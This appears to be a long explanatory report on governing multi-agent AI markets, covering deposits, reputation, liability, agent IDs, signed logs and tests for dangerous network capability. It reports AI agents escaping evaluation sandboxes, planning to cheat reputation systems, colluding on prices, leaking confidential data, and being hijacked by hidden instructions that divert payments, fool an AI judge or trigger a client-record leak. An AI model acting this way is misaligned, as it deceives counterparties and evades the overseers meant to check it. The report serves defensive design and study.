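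A closed trial is better at showing that a network is unsafe than that it is safe. Agents that collude over play money will probably collude over real money too, but agents that behave well may do so because nobody attacked them or because they had nothing to gain by misbehaving. Some trials that are meant to be closed also turn out not to be. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face from an evaluation that was supposed to have no internet access.

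If a trial of 3,000 transactions produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). An open market with a million transactions a day could then have 1,000 failures a day, even if the agents behaved as they had in the trial.

An operator can reduce the uncertainty by opening the channels in stages and predicting the failure rate before each one. The bank might begin with stored filings and play money. It could then let in live data but only record the trades its agents propose, without executing them. In the third stage, it might allow real trades of up to $1,000 a day. If the bank sees 2 failures per 1,000 tasks in the first stage and 10 in the second, the closed trial underestimated the rate by a factor of five. The bank should find out why before it lets the agents spend real money.

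Recorded trades don't move prices, so the second stage can't reveal a crash in which each agent's sale sets off the next. Trades of $1,000 a day are probably too small to reveal one either. Such a crash also depends on what other firms' agents do, and the bank's trial doesn't include those agents. To study it safely, several firms would have to put their agents into one closed market and let them trade at full scale.

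## Designing market rules that reward safe behaviour

A boundary limits what agents can do to the outside world, but inside it they will still do whatever is most profitable, so Tomašev and colleagues want the market's rules to make safe behaviour profitable. Often it isn't, because safety checks take time and computing power, and an agent that skips them can charge less and answer sooner. When buyers can't tell safe agents from unsafe ones, the cheaper unsafe agents drive out the safe ones, a problem known as adverse selection.

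Suppose a safe agent costs $1.20 a task to run and an unsafe one $1.00. The unsafe agent has a 2% chance of causing a $50 loss on each task, and the safe one a 0.2% chance. The expected losses per task are $1.00 and $0.10, so a buyer who knew which agent was which would pay up to $0.90 more for the safe one. A buyer who can't tell them apart takes the lower price. If the unsafe agent charges $1.10, the safe agent can't match it without losing money.

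### Certificates that command a higher price

Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let their holders charge more. In the example, a certificate could support any premium between the $0.20 that safety costs and the $0.90 that it is worth to the buyer.

Buyers won't pay the premium if enough of the losses fall on others. If outsiders bear $40 of every $50 loss, the buyer's own expected loss is $0.20 with the unsafe agent and $0.02 with the safe one. The buyer would then pay only $0.18 more for safety that costs $0.20 to provide, and would choose the unsafe agent even if the certificate were accurate. Setting the premium is also difficult because, as Tomašev and colleagues admit, the costs and risks of a complex task can't always be estimated in advance.

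A market could instead make the checks compulsory. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes building them into the market's infrastructure, so that no agent can undercut the others by skipping them. (The foundation that published the paper has its own token, which the proposed market would use.) Compulsory checks would remove unsafe agents' advantage inside that market, but agents in a market with laxer rules would still have it.

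### Charges for harm to others

When an agent's action harms outsiders, the market can charge the agent for it. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. Ideally the charge equals the harm, so the agent goes ahead only if it gains more than others lose.

Tomašev and colleagues apply this to a shared database that agents search for information. Duplicates and unverified summaries make searches more expensive and less accurate for everyone. Their fee for adding an entry depends on how closely it resembles existing verified entries. An entry that is 95% redundant incurs a high fee, while new, verifiable information incurs a low one.

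They don't suggest amounts, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose a completely redundant entry adds a hundred-thousandth of a cent to the cost of each later search, and other agents will run 10 million searches before the database deletes it, for a total harm of $1. If the fee is $1 multiplied by the entry's redundancy, an agent pays $0.95 to add an entry that is 95% redundant and $0.10 to add one that is 10% redundant. An agent that earns $0.30 from each entry loses $0.65 on the first and gains $0.20 on the second, so it stops adding near-duplicates.

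The fee fails when similarity is a poor measure of harm. A correction that changes one digit of a revenue figure is almost identical to the entry it corrects, so it incurs nearly the full fee. A second source that independently confirms the figure is also redundant, though useful. An invented figure resembles nothing in the database, so it can be added for a small fee unless somebody verifies it first. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable, and say that wider use of the fee would require ways to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem.

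### Small taxes on interactions

Messages cost agents almost nothing, so an agent can bombard a supplier with offers until one works. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on each interaction, modelled on the taxes economists have proposed to discourage rapid financial trading. At a tenth of a cent per message, two assistants that exchange 20 messages about a holiday booking pay 2 cents, while an agent that makes a million offers pays $1,000.

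The right tax rate on messages is hard to set. An agent that expects to gain $50,000 from its million offers will still make them, but a much higher rate would discourage useful messages, such as a request to double-check a figure. Agents already tend not to share facts that only they know, and the tax could make this worse. Owners can also avoid the tax by putting more into each message or by moving the work inside one firm, where the market doesn't count messages. Moving work inside one firm would leave the network with fewer owners and fewer records.

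### Reputation

A record of past dealings lets buyers avoid agents that have cheated, which discourages cheating if an agent loses more in future business than it gains today. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this over ten rounds with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. Sellers could pass off low-quality goods as high-quality, and buyers rated them afterwards. Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans and counted how often the answers showed an intention to exploit each of five weaknesses.

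| Weakness | How a seller exploits it | Intention found |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Cheats in the last rounds, when ratings no longer matter | 100% |
| Re-entry | Drops a bad record and returns under a new identity | 63% |
| Initial window | Cheats before it has any ratings | 43% |
| Value imbalance | Earns good ratings on cheap sales, then cheats on expensive ones | 23% |
| Reputation lag | Cheats before recent bad ratings appear | 16% |

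The experiment tested reputation under unfavourable conditions. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so sellers never lost a sale because of a bad rating. The sellers also knew when the market would end. Reputation would probably work better in a market with choosy buyers and no fixed end.

*Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a used-car market in which buyers could decline to buy and one dishonest owner controlled several of the twelve sellers. With three fake sellers, the owner took less than 5% of revenue. With nine, the owner took 10–17%, and bids fell from about ten per time step to six. Buyers avoided fraud fairly well, but partly by buying less overall. They didn't use seller ratings systematically, even though honest sellers' ratings were nearly perfect and the fake sellers' ratings fell to 0.4–0.5.

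In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest recording reputation in signed credentials. A marketplace might certify that a seller has completed 500 sales, and a buyer elsewhere could check the signature. Sellers could then carry a good record between marketplaces, but a credential is only as reliable as the marketplace that issued it. Credentials also don't stop an agent with a bad record from returning under a new name unless each agent has a persistent identity.

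### Whether agents make good buyers

Certificates and reputations reward safety only if buyers compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested whether AI agents do this in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find a business, such as a restaurant, that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

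When the researchers gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But when agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If newer models behave the same way, an agent that pauses for a safety check may lose the sale even if it has a certificate and charges no more than its rivals. A market could collect offers for a few seconds and show them together. This might well help, because the frontier models in the study showed almost no preference for businesses higher up a list of search results.

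Some businesses in the experiment claimed fake awards, invented reviews or hid instructions to the buyer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Buyers must therefore be able to verify a certificate with its issuer rather than rely on the seller's description.

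### Forfeitable deposits

A deposit punishes misconduct even if the agent has no future business to lose. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent place money in escrow before it takes on high-consequence work. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the money goes to the victim or to an insurance pool.

Suppose misconduct gains an agent $1,000, which it keeps whether or not anyone catches it, and that the market catches 20% of misconduct. With a deposit of D, the agent expects to gain

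$1,000 − 0.2D,

which is negative only if D exceeds $5,000. If the market also takes back the $1,000 from agents it catches, $4,000 is enough. If it catches only 5% of misconduct and takes nothing back, the deposit must exceed $20,000.

The rate of detection is usually uncertain. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of rules for agent economies, estimates that one of its levels of checking detects between 33% and 67% of misconduct. The minimum deposit in the example would then be between about $1,500 and $3,000. The paper also estimates that its most basic level of checking has about zero chance of detecting manipulation of timing, so no deposit would deter that offence at that level.

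One deposit may also have to cover several jobs. If an agent can cheat on ten jobs before the results of any check come back, it gains $10,000. If the checks are independent, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so the deposit must exceed about $11,200.

Lei and colleagues tested deposits in their market. An honest high-quality sale earned the seller $4, and a fake one earned $6. A seller could back its claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, and a buyer could challenge the claim for $1. If buyers challenge a fraction p of fakes, a fake earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the honest $4 if p exceeds 1/4. With deposits available, fakes fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and both sellers and buyers did better.

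These averages come from only five runs, and the number of fakes varied a lot between runs. In other versions of the market, the researchers let sellers exchange messages and planted news of financial trouble. Fakes were rare in these versions even without deposits. Deposits reduced them further when the planted news was about higher fees or debts, but made little difference when it was about a price war. The platform still fixed all the prices, so talk of a price war changed the sellers' behaviour without changing the profit from cheating.

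### What deposits cost honest agents

Checks sometimes accuse the innocent. Let g be the gain from misconduct, p the chance that a guilty agent forfeits its deposit, and e the chance that an honest one does. Honesty pays better than cheating only if

D > g / (p − e),

and an honest agent loses eD per job on average. With g = $1,000, p = 20% and e = 1%, the deposit must exceed $5,263 and honesty costs about $53 a job. If honest work earns a profit of $40, honest agents will leave the market.

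Better detection helps, but only if false accusations don't rise with it. If the detection rate p rises to 60% and the false accusation rate e stays at 1%, the required deposit falls to about $1,700 and honest agents lose $17 a job on average. If the stricter check also raises e to 5%, the deposit still falls to about $1,800, but honest agents lose $91 a job.

The definition of an error matters too. In *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI services, a human auditor can forfeit money for voting against the consensus. An honest auditor can therefore lose money for being right when most others are wrong, which discourages the dissent that an audit needs.

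Deposits also tie up money. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a theoretical study of agents without persistent identities, assumes that honest work earns more than the cost of tying up that money. According to the study, a larger deposit might otherwise make misconduct more tempting, because honest work would no longer be worth continuing. Large firms can fund deposits more easily than small ones, so the rule may also reduce the number of owners.

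Newcomers are a particular difficulty because a cheat can return under a new identity. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) calculates how low initial trust in newcomers must be for a cheat to gain nothing by doing this. In its scheme, lower initial trust may expose honest newcomers to larger penalties.

### Why no deposit covers a catastrophe

Suppose a job has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and a $100 precaution would remove the risk. The expected damage is $10,000, so the precaution is worth taking. But it saves an owner with a $5,000 deposit only half a cent in expected forfeits. The deposit would have to exceed $100 million to make the precaution worthwhile for the owner, and it would have to be $10 billion to compensate the victims.

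Few owners could raise such sums, and insurance also has limits. If the catastrophe destroys the market or the courts, there may be nobody left to collect the money, and if it kills people, money can't undo the deaths. Losing money may also not deter an agent that has goals other than money. For such risks, the market's rules have to forbid the dangerous action or withhold the access that makes it possible.

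### Payment on verified completion

Buyers can also discourage bad work by refusing to pay for it. A smart contract is a program that holds the buyer's payment and releases it only when certain conditions are met. The bank's contract with Agent A might require the agent to deliver a report by Friday, keep computing costs under a limit and not use client records. An ordinary program can check all of these conditions if it has reliable logs.

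A smart contract can't check whether an analysis of trends is sound. Tomašev and colleagues would give that decision to an AI judge, a model that reads the work and the contract and returns a pass or a fail. The smart contract then acts on the verdict.

If agents can manipulate the judge, they have less reason to do the work. Suppose a job pays $100. Honest work costs $60 and passes 95% of the time, so it earns $35 on average. A fake costs $5 and contains hidden text that tells the judge to pass it. The fake is more profitable if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. Even if each attempt has only a 10% chance of fooling the judge, an agent that can resubmit at almost no cost has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, so the fake earns about $60 on average. Contracts should therefore limit resubmissions or charge for them.

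A manipulated judge also undermines the other rules. Each false pass improves the agent's reputation and returns its deposit. An attacker might also persuade the judge to fail a rival's good work so that the rival loses its deposit. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly. If ordinary programs checked everything they could, the judge would have fewer decisions to get wrong.

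A market can delay payment to allow time for challenges. In *TAO* (2025), a system for verifying the computations of neural networks, the worker and any challenger both put down deposits, and whoever loses the dispute forfeits money. Random audits catch some of the cheating that nobody challenges. If buyers challenge 15% of bad jobs, auditors examine another 10%, and a fifth of these checks miss the problem, the market catches 20% of misconduct, the same rate as in the deposit example. The challenger's deposit discourages frivolous complaints, but it may also deter small buyers with valid complaints.

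### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Even agents that deliver honest work can harm buyers by keeping prices high. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues simulated a market where a few competing sellers set prices using Q-learning algorithms, which try different actions and keep a running estimate of the reward from each one in each situation. The algorithms never communicated, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes how, when one algorithm cut its price, the other did too, and prices then slowly rose again. This looked like a threat that kept both from undercutting.

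Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with two sellers and again found high prices. But they concluded that the apparent punishment didn't explain these prices, because undercutting could have been profitable and the algorithms never tried it. When the researchers stopped the learning and paired algorithms from separate runs, coordination fell by 80%. A test for punishment could therefore miss high prices of this kind, and changing agents' trading partners might lower prices.

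The original algorithms needed about a million steps to learn, or 114 years if prices change hourly, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026). The study found that more advanced algorithms sometimes learn much faster. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) does cite some field evidence on pricing software in general, from a study of filling stations. The software raised margins only where a station had competitors, as one would expect if it weakened competition.

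Language models can keep prices above the competitive level without a million steps of learning. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two agents that valued future profits charged 22% more than the competitive price. Three agents charged 36% more, four 11%, and five only 3%. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning algorithm prevented lasting coordination. The wording of instructions matters too. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents given one prompt expressed more concern about price wars, while agents given another talked more about undercutting.

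Changing partners may not work for language models. In a small pilot with GPT-6 Luna, *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found collusion in three of five markets with two sellers, and prices above the monopoly level in the other two. Fresh replacements ended the collusion, but they did so by opening with even higher prices, near the maximum allowed.

High prices that sellers reach without communicating are generally lawful, so a market operator that wants to prevent them needs its own rules. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that agents could converge on harmful strategies without communicating. For example, sellers might all drop an expensive safety check after seeing others do so.

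### Limits on concentration

These price experiments suggest keeping at least five independent sellers in each line of work. A 20% cap on each seller's share would ensure this. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about power than prices. They would tax excessive accumulation of computing power and flag agents that seek too much influence.

To limit market concentration, a regulator has to choose what to measure, where to set the limit, and whether it applies to agents or owners. A limit on agents achieves little, because an owner with 60% of the market can register three agents with 20% each. A limit on owners works better, but five owners who rent the same model may still act alike. If only one specialist can do a job well, a strict cap could also stop it from doing some of that work. A tax that rises with market share would let the specialist keep working while making further growth more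 expensive.

### What markets leave out

These rules change what agents earn, but a market still rewards what somebody pays for, whether or not it does good. Agents that speed up an investor's trades may earn far more than agents that study a disease that mainly affects poor people. Agents may also treat the penalty for breaking a rule as a business expense, for example if breaking it gains them $20,000 and the expected penalty is $5,000.

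One partial remedy discussed in *Virtual Agent Economies* is to pay agents for progress towards goals that society has chosen. This requires a measure of progress, and agents may learn to score well on it without achieving the goals.

The other remedy is to give people more equal purchasing power. Following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Tomašev and colleagues consider giving every user the same amount of agent currency, which the users' agents spend at auctions for shared resources such as computing power and datasets. The result is fair if it passes Dworkin's envy test, meaning that no user would rather have another user's purchases and leftover currency. Suppose two users start with 100 credits each, and one buys computing time for 70 while the other buys early access to a dataset for 40. The first now has computing time and 30 credits, and the second has the dataset and 60 credits. The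 auction passes if neither would rather have what the other has.

Even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid better and do more with what it buys. A fair allocation can also produce less in total, a loss that economists call the price of fairness. One person could claim many budgets by inventing users, so the scheme needs proof that each user is a real and distinct person. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would get nothing from the auction unless the market provided for them separately.

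## Tracing actions to agents and to the people responsible

In a market, taking an agent's deposit or lowering its reputation requires knowing which agent caused the harm. Making somebody pay also requires knowing who is responsible for that agent. In its report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the Gradient Institute calls the first problem causal attribution and the second principal attribution. An investigator can solve either problem without solving the other.

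### Following a leak back through five agents

Suppose the earlier leak of a bank's client records to a stranger involved five agents and three owners. The bank runs Agent A, the orchestrator, and Agent C, which opens the records. A news service runs Agent B and a sub-agent, B2, which B created to read web pages. A cloud provider runs Agent D, which sends files. B2 read a page with a hidden instruction to send client records to an outside address, and copied the instruction into its summary. B passed the summary to A, A asked C for the records, and C gave them to D to send.

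The investigator starts with the stranger's copy and works backwards:

| Step back | Record needed | Who holds it | What could break the trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the message to D | A delivery log that identifies the sending agent | Cloud provider | The provider runs 40 copies of D under one name |
| From D to C | C's request | Cloud provider and bank | C uses an account that it shares with other bank programs |
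| From C to A | A's instruction to C | Bank | The bank kept only finished reports |
| From A to B | B's summary, as A received it | Bank and news service | The two firms' logs have no task number in common |
| From B to B2 | A record that B created B2, and the page that B2 read | News service | B2 shut down after its job and nobody kept its log |

One missing record is enough to stop the search. If each of the five records has a 90% chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that all five survive is only about 59%.

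Even a complete trail may not show who was at fault. B2 repeated an instruction that it should have ignored, A treated a news summary as a request, C released the records, and D didn't question the address. The Gradient Institute also describes diffuse causation, in which harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable. No single action is decisive in such cases, so an investigator can attribute the harm only to the whole group.

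### Identity for each running agent

The 40 copies of D share a model and a name, so the investigator needs an identifier for the particular copy that sent the file. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance, roughly one running copy with its own user and history. An instance's ID can also link to the instance that created it and to any it creates, so B2's ID would lead to B even after B2 had shut down.

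Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that creates several sub-agents to make scam phone calls, perhaps through different companies. The telephone service stores each sub-agent's ID with its calls, and the police follow the links from those IDs back to the original agent and its user. The researchers concede that the police might be able to trace the calls through internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time.

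Existing credentials are poorly suited to tracing actions to agents and the people responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that the token that lets an agent use an online service works only for that service and can't link a sub-agent to its creator. Internet addresses change, and several users may share one.

An ID also has to lead to a person or company. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) proposes admitting an agent to the market only after someone has verified its owner's legal identity and tied that identity to the agent's cryptographic key. The same rule would apply to agents that other agents create.

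Such keys come in pairs. An agent signs a message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature on C's request to D shows that somebody with C's private key signed exactly that request. It doesn't show that the signer was C, because a thief could have copied the key. If ten programs share the key, the signature narrows the search only to those ten. The signature also doesn't show intent, because C would have produced the same one whether it was malicious, faulty or deceived.

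### Logs that reveal tampering

The investigator also needs to know that nobody has altered the records since the leak. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different string. In a hash-linked log, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the i-th record and H is the hash function. Suppose entry 3 says that A asked C for client records, and the bank later deletes the word "client". The third hash changes, so the fourth no longer matches, and neither does any after it.

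The bank could recalculate all the later hashes so that the altered log looked consistent. To prevent this, it has to give outsiders its latest hash at regular intervals. If it sends one to the news service every minute, it can secretly rewrite at most the last minute of its log.

This protects entries only once they are in the log. If the bank never recorded A's instruction, or recorded a false one, every hash will still match. Comparing two firms' logs can expose some of these errors. If D's log contains a request from C and C's log doesn't, at least one of them is wrong, and C's signature on the request would suggest that it's C's. The Gradient Institute recommends that each firm sign its own part of the shared record. By signing, the firm vouches for the record's accuracy, but the signature doesn't prove that the action took place.

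A log of outputs alone would also miss the start of this leak, because the hidden instruction was in something B2 read. Tomašev and colleagues want standard logs to include prompts, tool calls and the state of the environment.

### Records of delegated authority

The instruction reached D through B2, B, A and C, but the authority to act started with A, the bank's orchestrator. A had delegated news-gathering to B, which delegated some of it to B2. A had also delegated work to C, which passed some to D. A record of these delegations would show A at the top of both branches but would not mention the web page. The investigator therefore needs the messages to see where the instruction came from, and the delegations to see who was allowed to act on it.

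*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests recording authority in tokens whose permissions narrow at each handover. The bank might give A a token to read client records until Friday. A could pass C a version that covers only one client's records, and C could let D send the result only to bank staff. Each agent can add restrictions but can't remove any. A system that enforced the token would have blocked the message to the stranger. If D had bypassed the enforcement, the token would at least show that D exceeded its authority.

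Agents have to check their authority when they act, not just when they start. The Gradient Institute gives the example of a purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit. Its owner cuts the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation, but the agent checked its limit only at the beginning and closes a deal for more than $10,000.

A valid token shows that an agent had permission, not that it used the permission sensibly. Security engineers call an agent a confused deputy when it has permission for an action and performs it for someone who lacks that permission. If C's token had allowed C to send records anywhere, the leak would have looked fully authorised.

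The bank has no contract with B2 and may have no way to inspect it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose that B check B2's work, sign a report on it and pass the report to A. The bank would then rely on B's ability to check, so the three also suggest that a third party certify B's methods. The signed report proves that B vouched for B2, but it is of little use if B didn't check the work.

### Standards in use in 2026

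In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described identity systems for agents as being at an early stage, and said it was too soon to know whether they would work at scale. By August 2026 there were several standards, each covering part of the trail:

- Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself in its requests to websites.
- Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials let an agent prove who it is, and carry signed statements about itself, without one central issuer.
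- AIUC-1, a standard for firms that deploy agents, makes a log of the full chain of actions mandatory.
- A2A supports signed agent cards.
- AP2, a payment protocol, uses signed mandates to record that a person allowed an agent to spend money.

Even together, these standards don't provide a complete trail from an action to the people responsible for it. In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues noted that A2A had no standard place for a chain of signatures and that MCP didn't support long chains of delegation. AP2 could record who authorised a payment but not whether the work was good. According to the Gradient Institute, no institution has clearly taken charge of making different vendors' identity systems work together.

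Adoption is also voluntary on the open internet. A commercial platform can issue IDs to its own agents, but people who run agents on their own machines have no similar issuer, and many agents have no verifiable identity. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. In the example, the bank could trace the step from C to A with existing tools, but it could trace the steps between firms only if all three had agreed on common records beforehand.

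### Choosing who is liable

Even a complete trail doesn't settle who should pay for the loss. One way to decide is to ask which parties each liability rule would encourage to be careful. As an example with invented figures, suppose such a leak has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cause a $1 million loss, so the expected loss is $20,000 a year. Each party can take one precaution.

| Who pays for a leak | Precaution | Yearly cost | Leaks prevented | Precaution plus remaining loss |
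|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of B2's model | Trains it to resist hidden instructions | $8,000 | 50% | $18,000 |
| Operator of B2 (news service) | Filters web pages | $5,000 | 50% | $15,000 |
| Operator of D (cloud provider) | Checks recipients | $6,000 | 60% | $14,000 |
| Operator of the orchestrator (bank) | Requires approval before client records leave | $3,000 | 90% | $5,000 |

Whoever bears the whole loss will take its own precaution, because each precaution saves more than it costs. The other parties then have no financial reason to act. Making the bank liable is best here, since it controls the records and can protect them cheaply.

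That ranking could change with the type of harm. A developer can fix a model once for every network that uses it, so its cost per network may be far below $8,000. But the developer can't know which records a customer will connect. Making the agent's operator liable means choosing between the agent that made the first mistake and the one that did the final damage. Making the orchestrator's operator liable is simpler, but some networks have no orchestrator. This rule also gives the bank a reason to let a small company with no assets run Agent A.

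Tomašev and colleagues point to corporate law as a model for the fourth option, which treats the collective as a firm. A firm is liable as a single entity, so its victims don't have to work out which employee was at fault. This would help most when many agents contributed to the harm. How much care the members take depends on how they divide the damages. If three owners pay equal shares, the bank's precaution saves it a third of $18,000, or $6,000, which is more than the $3,000 the precaution costs. If there are ten owners, it saves the bank only $1,800, so neither the bank nor any other owner takes precautions.

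A firm can avoid this because its managers can order the precaution and it can pay the damages from its assets. An open network has no managers or shared assets unless its members create them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that agent collectives would need new technical and legal structures.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* instead proposes assigning liability along the chain of contracts. Each party is liable to whoever hired it, even if a subcontractor was at fault, and then seeks compensation from that subcontractor. The clients would claim from the bank. The bank could recover money from the news service if their contract covered unsafe summaries, but probably not from the cloud provider, which sent what C asked it to send. This gives the bank a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. The approach works less well if a supplier can't pay, and it gives nothing to outsiders who have no contract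 with any of the parties.

In a long chain, the person who made the first request can't be expected to check the tenth subcontractor. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for new authority. In practice, the agent's owner would be the one accepting liability. C, for example, might have to stop and ask before handing client records to another firm's agent. The person who approves the handover needs enough time and information to refuse it, because otherwise the firebreak only adds someone to blame.

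### What insurance adds

The clients can recover little through liability if the responsible party has only $50,000. Insurance can pay them in full without requiring the owner to set aside the whole sum, as a forfeitable deposit would. Insurance could also compensate victims when nobody can establish who was responsible.

Insurers can encourage care by charging less to cover safer agents and refusing to cover those without basic controls. If the bank's approval rule lowers its premium by $18,000, the bank will be willing to spend $3,000 on it. If everyone pays the same premium, an insured bank has little financial reason to adopt the rule.

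To set such premiums, an insurer has to know how often losses occur and how large they are. If 100 similar networks run for a year without a leak, each network's yearly chance of a leak could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). The expected yearly cost of covering one network against a $1 million loss could then be anywhere from almost nothing to $30,000. The insurer would need about 100 recorded leaks to estimate the rate to within about 20%, and by then the agents may be running on different models.

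Data of this kind are scarce. The Gradient Institute reports that public incident databases mostly list harms that have become public, and that firms worried about their reputations have reason to keep other failures quiet. An insurer could learn a lot about which precautions work from failures that a firm contained in time, but these are the least likely to appear in the databases.

The insurer also needs to know which agents might fail together. If it covers 1,000 networks, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, it expects to pay $20 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay much more than $30 million. If all the networks depend on one model and fail together, the insurer usually pays nothing but has a 2% chance each year of owing $1 billion. Insurers therefore need records of which model each agent runs on, as investigators do.

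### Objections to tracing

Tracing threatens privacy, because logs of an assistant's activities can reveal a great deal about its user, discourage whistleblowers and help attackers choose targets. Chan and colleagues reply that tying an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the person's name. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only when there's good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. A counterparty might learn only that some real person is responsible. This is a reasonable answer for most dealings, but thieves could still break into the intermediary's database, and a government could demand its contents.

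Checking and recording every step also costs money. An extra 50 cents hardly matters on a $5,000 payment, but it more than doubles the price of a 40-cent search. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero suggest cheaper service for routine tasks and stricter checks for important ones. They worry that safety could become a luxury, so they want a minimum level of reliability for every user. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues likewise recommend starting with limited trials, in areas such as large payments and contact with people.

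Forgery is a harder problem. Encryption and signatures make an ID difficult to alter or invent, but an owner can lend a genuine ID and a thief can steal one. Signatures are also useless if nobody checks them, as happened with one of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. The body that issues certificates may be careless. TRUSTe often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them, and a 2009 study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified sites. Chan and colleagues conclude that an ID shouldn't be the only evidence against anyone, because a false match could ruin an innocent user who lacks the expertise to challenge it.

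Compulsory IDs could also shut out people who run their own agents, or force them to rent agents from large companies. Chan and colleagues suggest issuing IDs through an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for website owners to get security certificates. They also suggest letting agents without IDs keep using most services, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests. This could keep small participants in the market, but it could also help people who have a reason to avoid being traced.

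## Detecting when a network becomes generally capable or dangerous

Tracing starts after something has gone wrong. To act sooner, an overseer has to notice when a network becomes generally capable or dangerous. A network is generally capable if it can do almost anything that people routinely do, and dangerous if it can do even one seriously harmful thing, such as breaking into a hospital's computers.

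A network may become dangerous long before it becomes general, because a single harmful act needs fewer skills. Suppose that general capability takes 20 skills, that a certain attack takes three of them, and that a network has an independent 80% chance of having each skill. It then has a 51% chance of having the three skills and about a 1% chance of having all 20. A network could also become general first and still be unable to design a weapon, because people don't routinely design weapons. Overseers therefore need separate tests for generality and danger.

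### Testing for one dangerous ability

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) offers a formal test. Let A₁ to Aₙ be the sets of capabilities that the members have, and let B be a combination of capabilities that makes some harm possible. The network is unsafe exactly when, for at least one such B,

B ⊆ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ,

which means that the members between them have everything in B. In the bank's leak, B consisted of reading web pages, opening client records and sending messages outside the bank. Once somebody has listed the dangerous combinations, a program can check a group quickly, so a market could repeat the check whenever an agent joins.

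The check misses any combination of skills that isn't on the list, treats a skill as something an agent either has or lacks, and ignores whether the members can work together. An open network of a million agents probably contains nearly every combination, so the check would always report danger. It is more useful for small groups whose members can reach one another.

An overseer can also set the network a harmless version of the dangerous task. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) did this with finding security weaknesses, in 600 runs. A group of independent agents found the most weaknesses that a verifier could confirm, while a single agent was the most efficient. More centralised groups didn't gain enough to make up for the extra work of coordinating. An overseer who tested only for gains from communication would have missed the most capable arrangement.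 An attack does the same harm whether the attackers cooperated or just made more attempts, so a danger test should give the network as large a budget as it could obtain in practice.

Testers also need to look at how a network succeeds, because they can miss more important results if they record only whether it passed. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some teams without the necessary tools passed a task by escaping from their sandbox. In another task, a customer and a vendor agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks of the outcome, but the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information along the way.

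Harmful behaviour may also take time to appear. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources advises testing the assembled system over many rounds, in conditions close to real use, because question-and-answer tests generally won't reveal failures that build up through interaction.

### Signs of general capability

For general capability, Tomašev and colleagues propose several signs:

- The network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide range of domains.
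- The hardest task that any coalition of agents can complete keeps getting harder, and new collaborations produce new abilities more often.
- Some agents settle into a stable, densely connected subgroup, which the paper calls an "intelligence core".
- The network's success rate jumps while it is also accumulating resources and coordinating more closely.

The first two signs are direct evidence of ability, but an overseer has to run tests to find them. Dense subgroups and jumps in resources are easier to monitor because they show up in ordinary logs, but both can have innocent causes. Tomašev and colleagues don't say how dense a subgroup or how large a jump should count as a sign.

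### Counting the tasks that only the network can solve

An overseer can turn the first sign into a procedure:

1. Collect new tasks from every domain that matters, with answers that a program or an expert can check.
2. Run each member alone on every task.
3. Run the network on the same tasks.
4. List the tasks that the network solved and every member failed.
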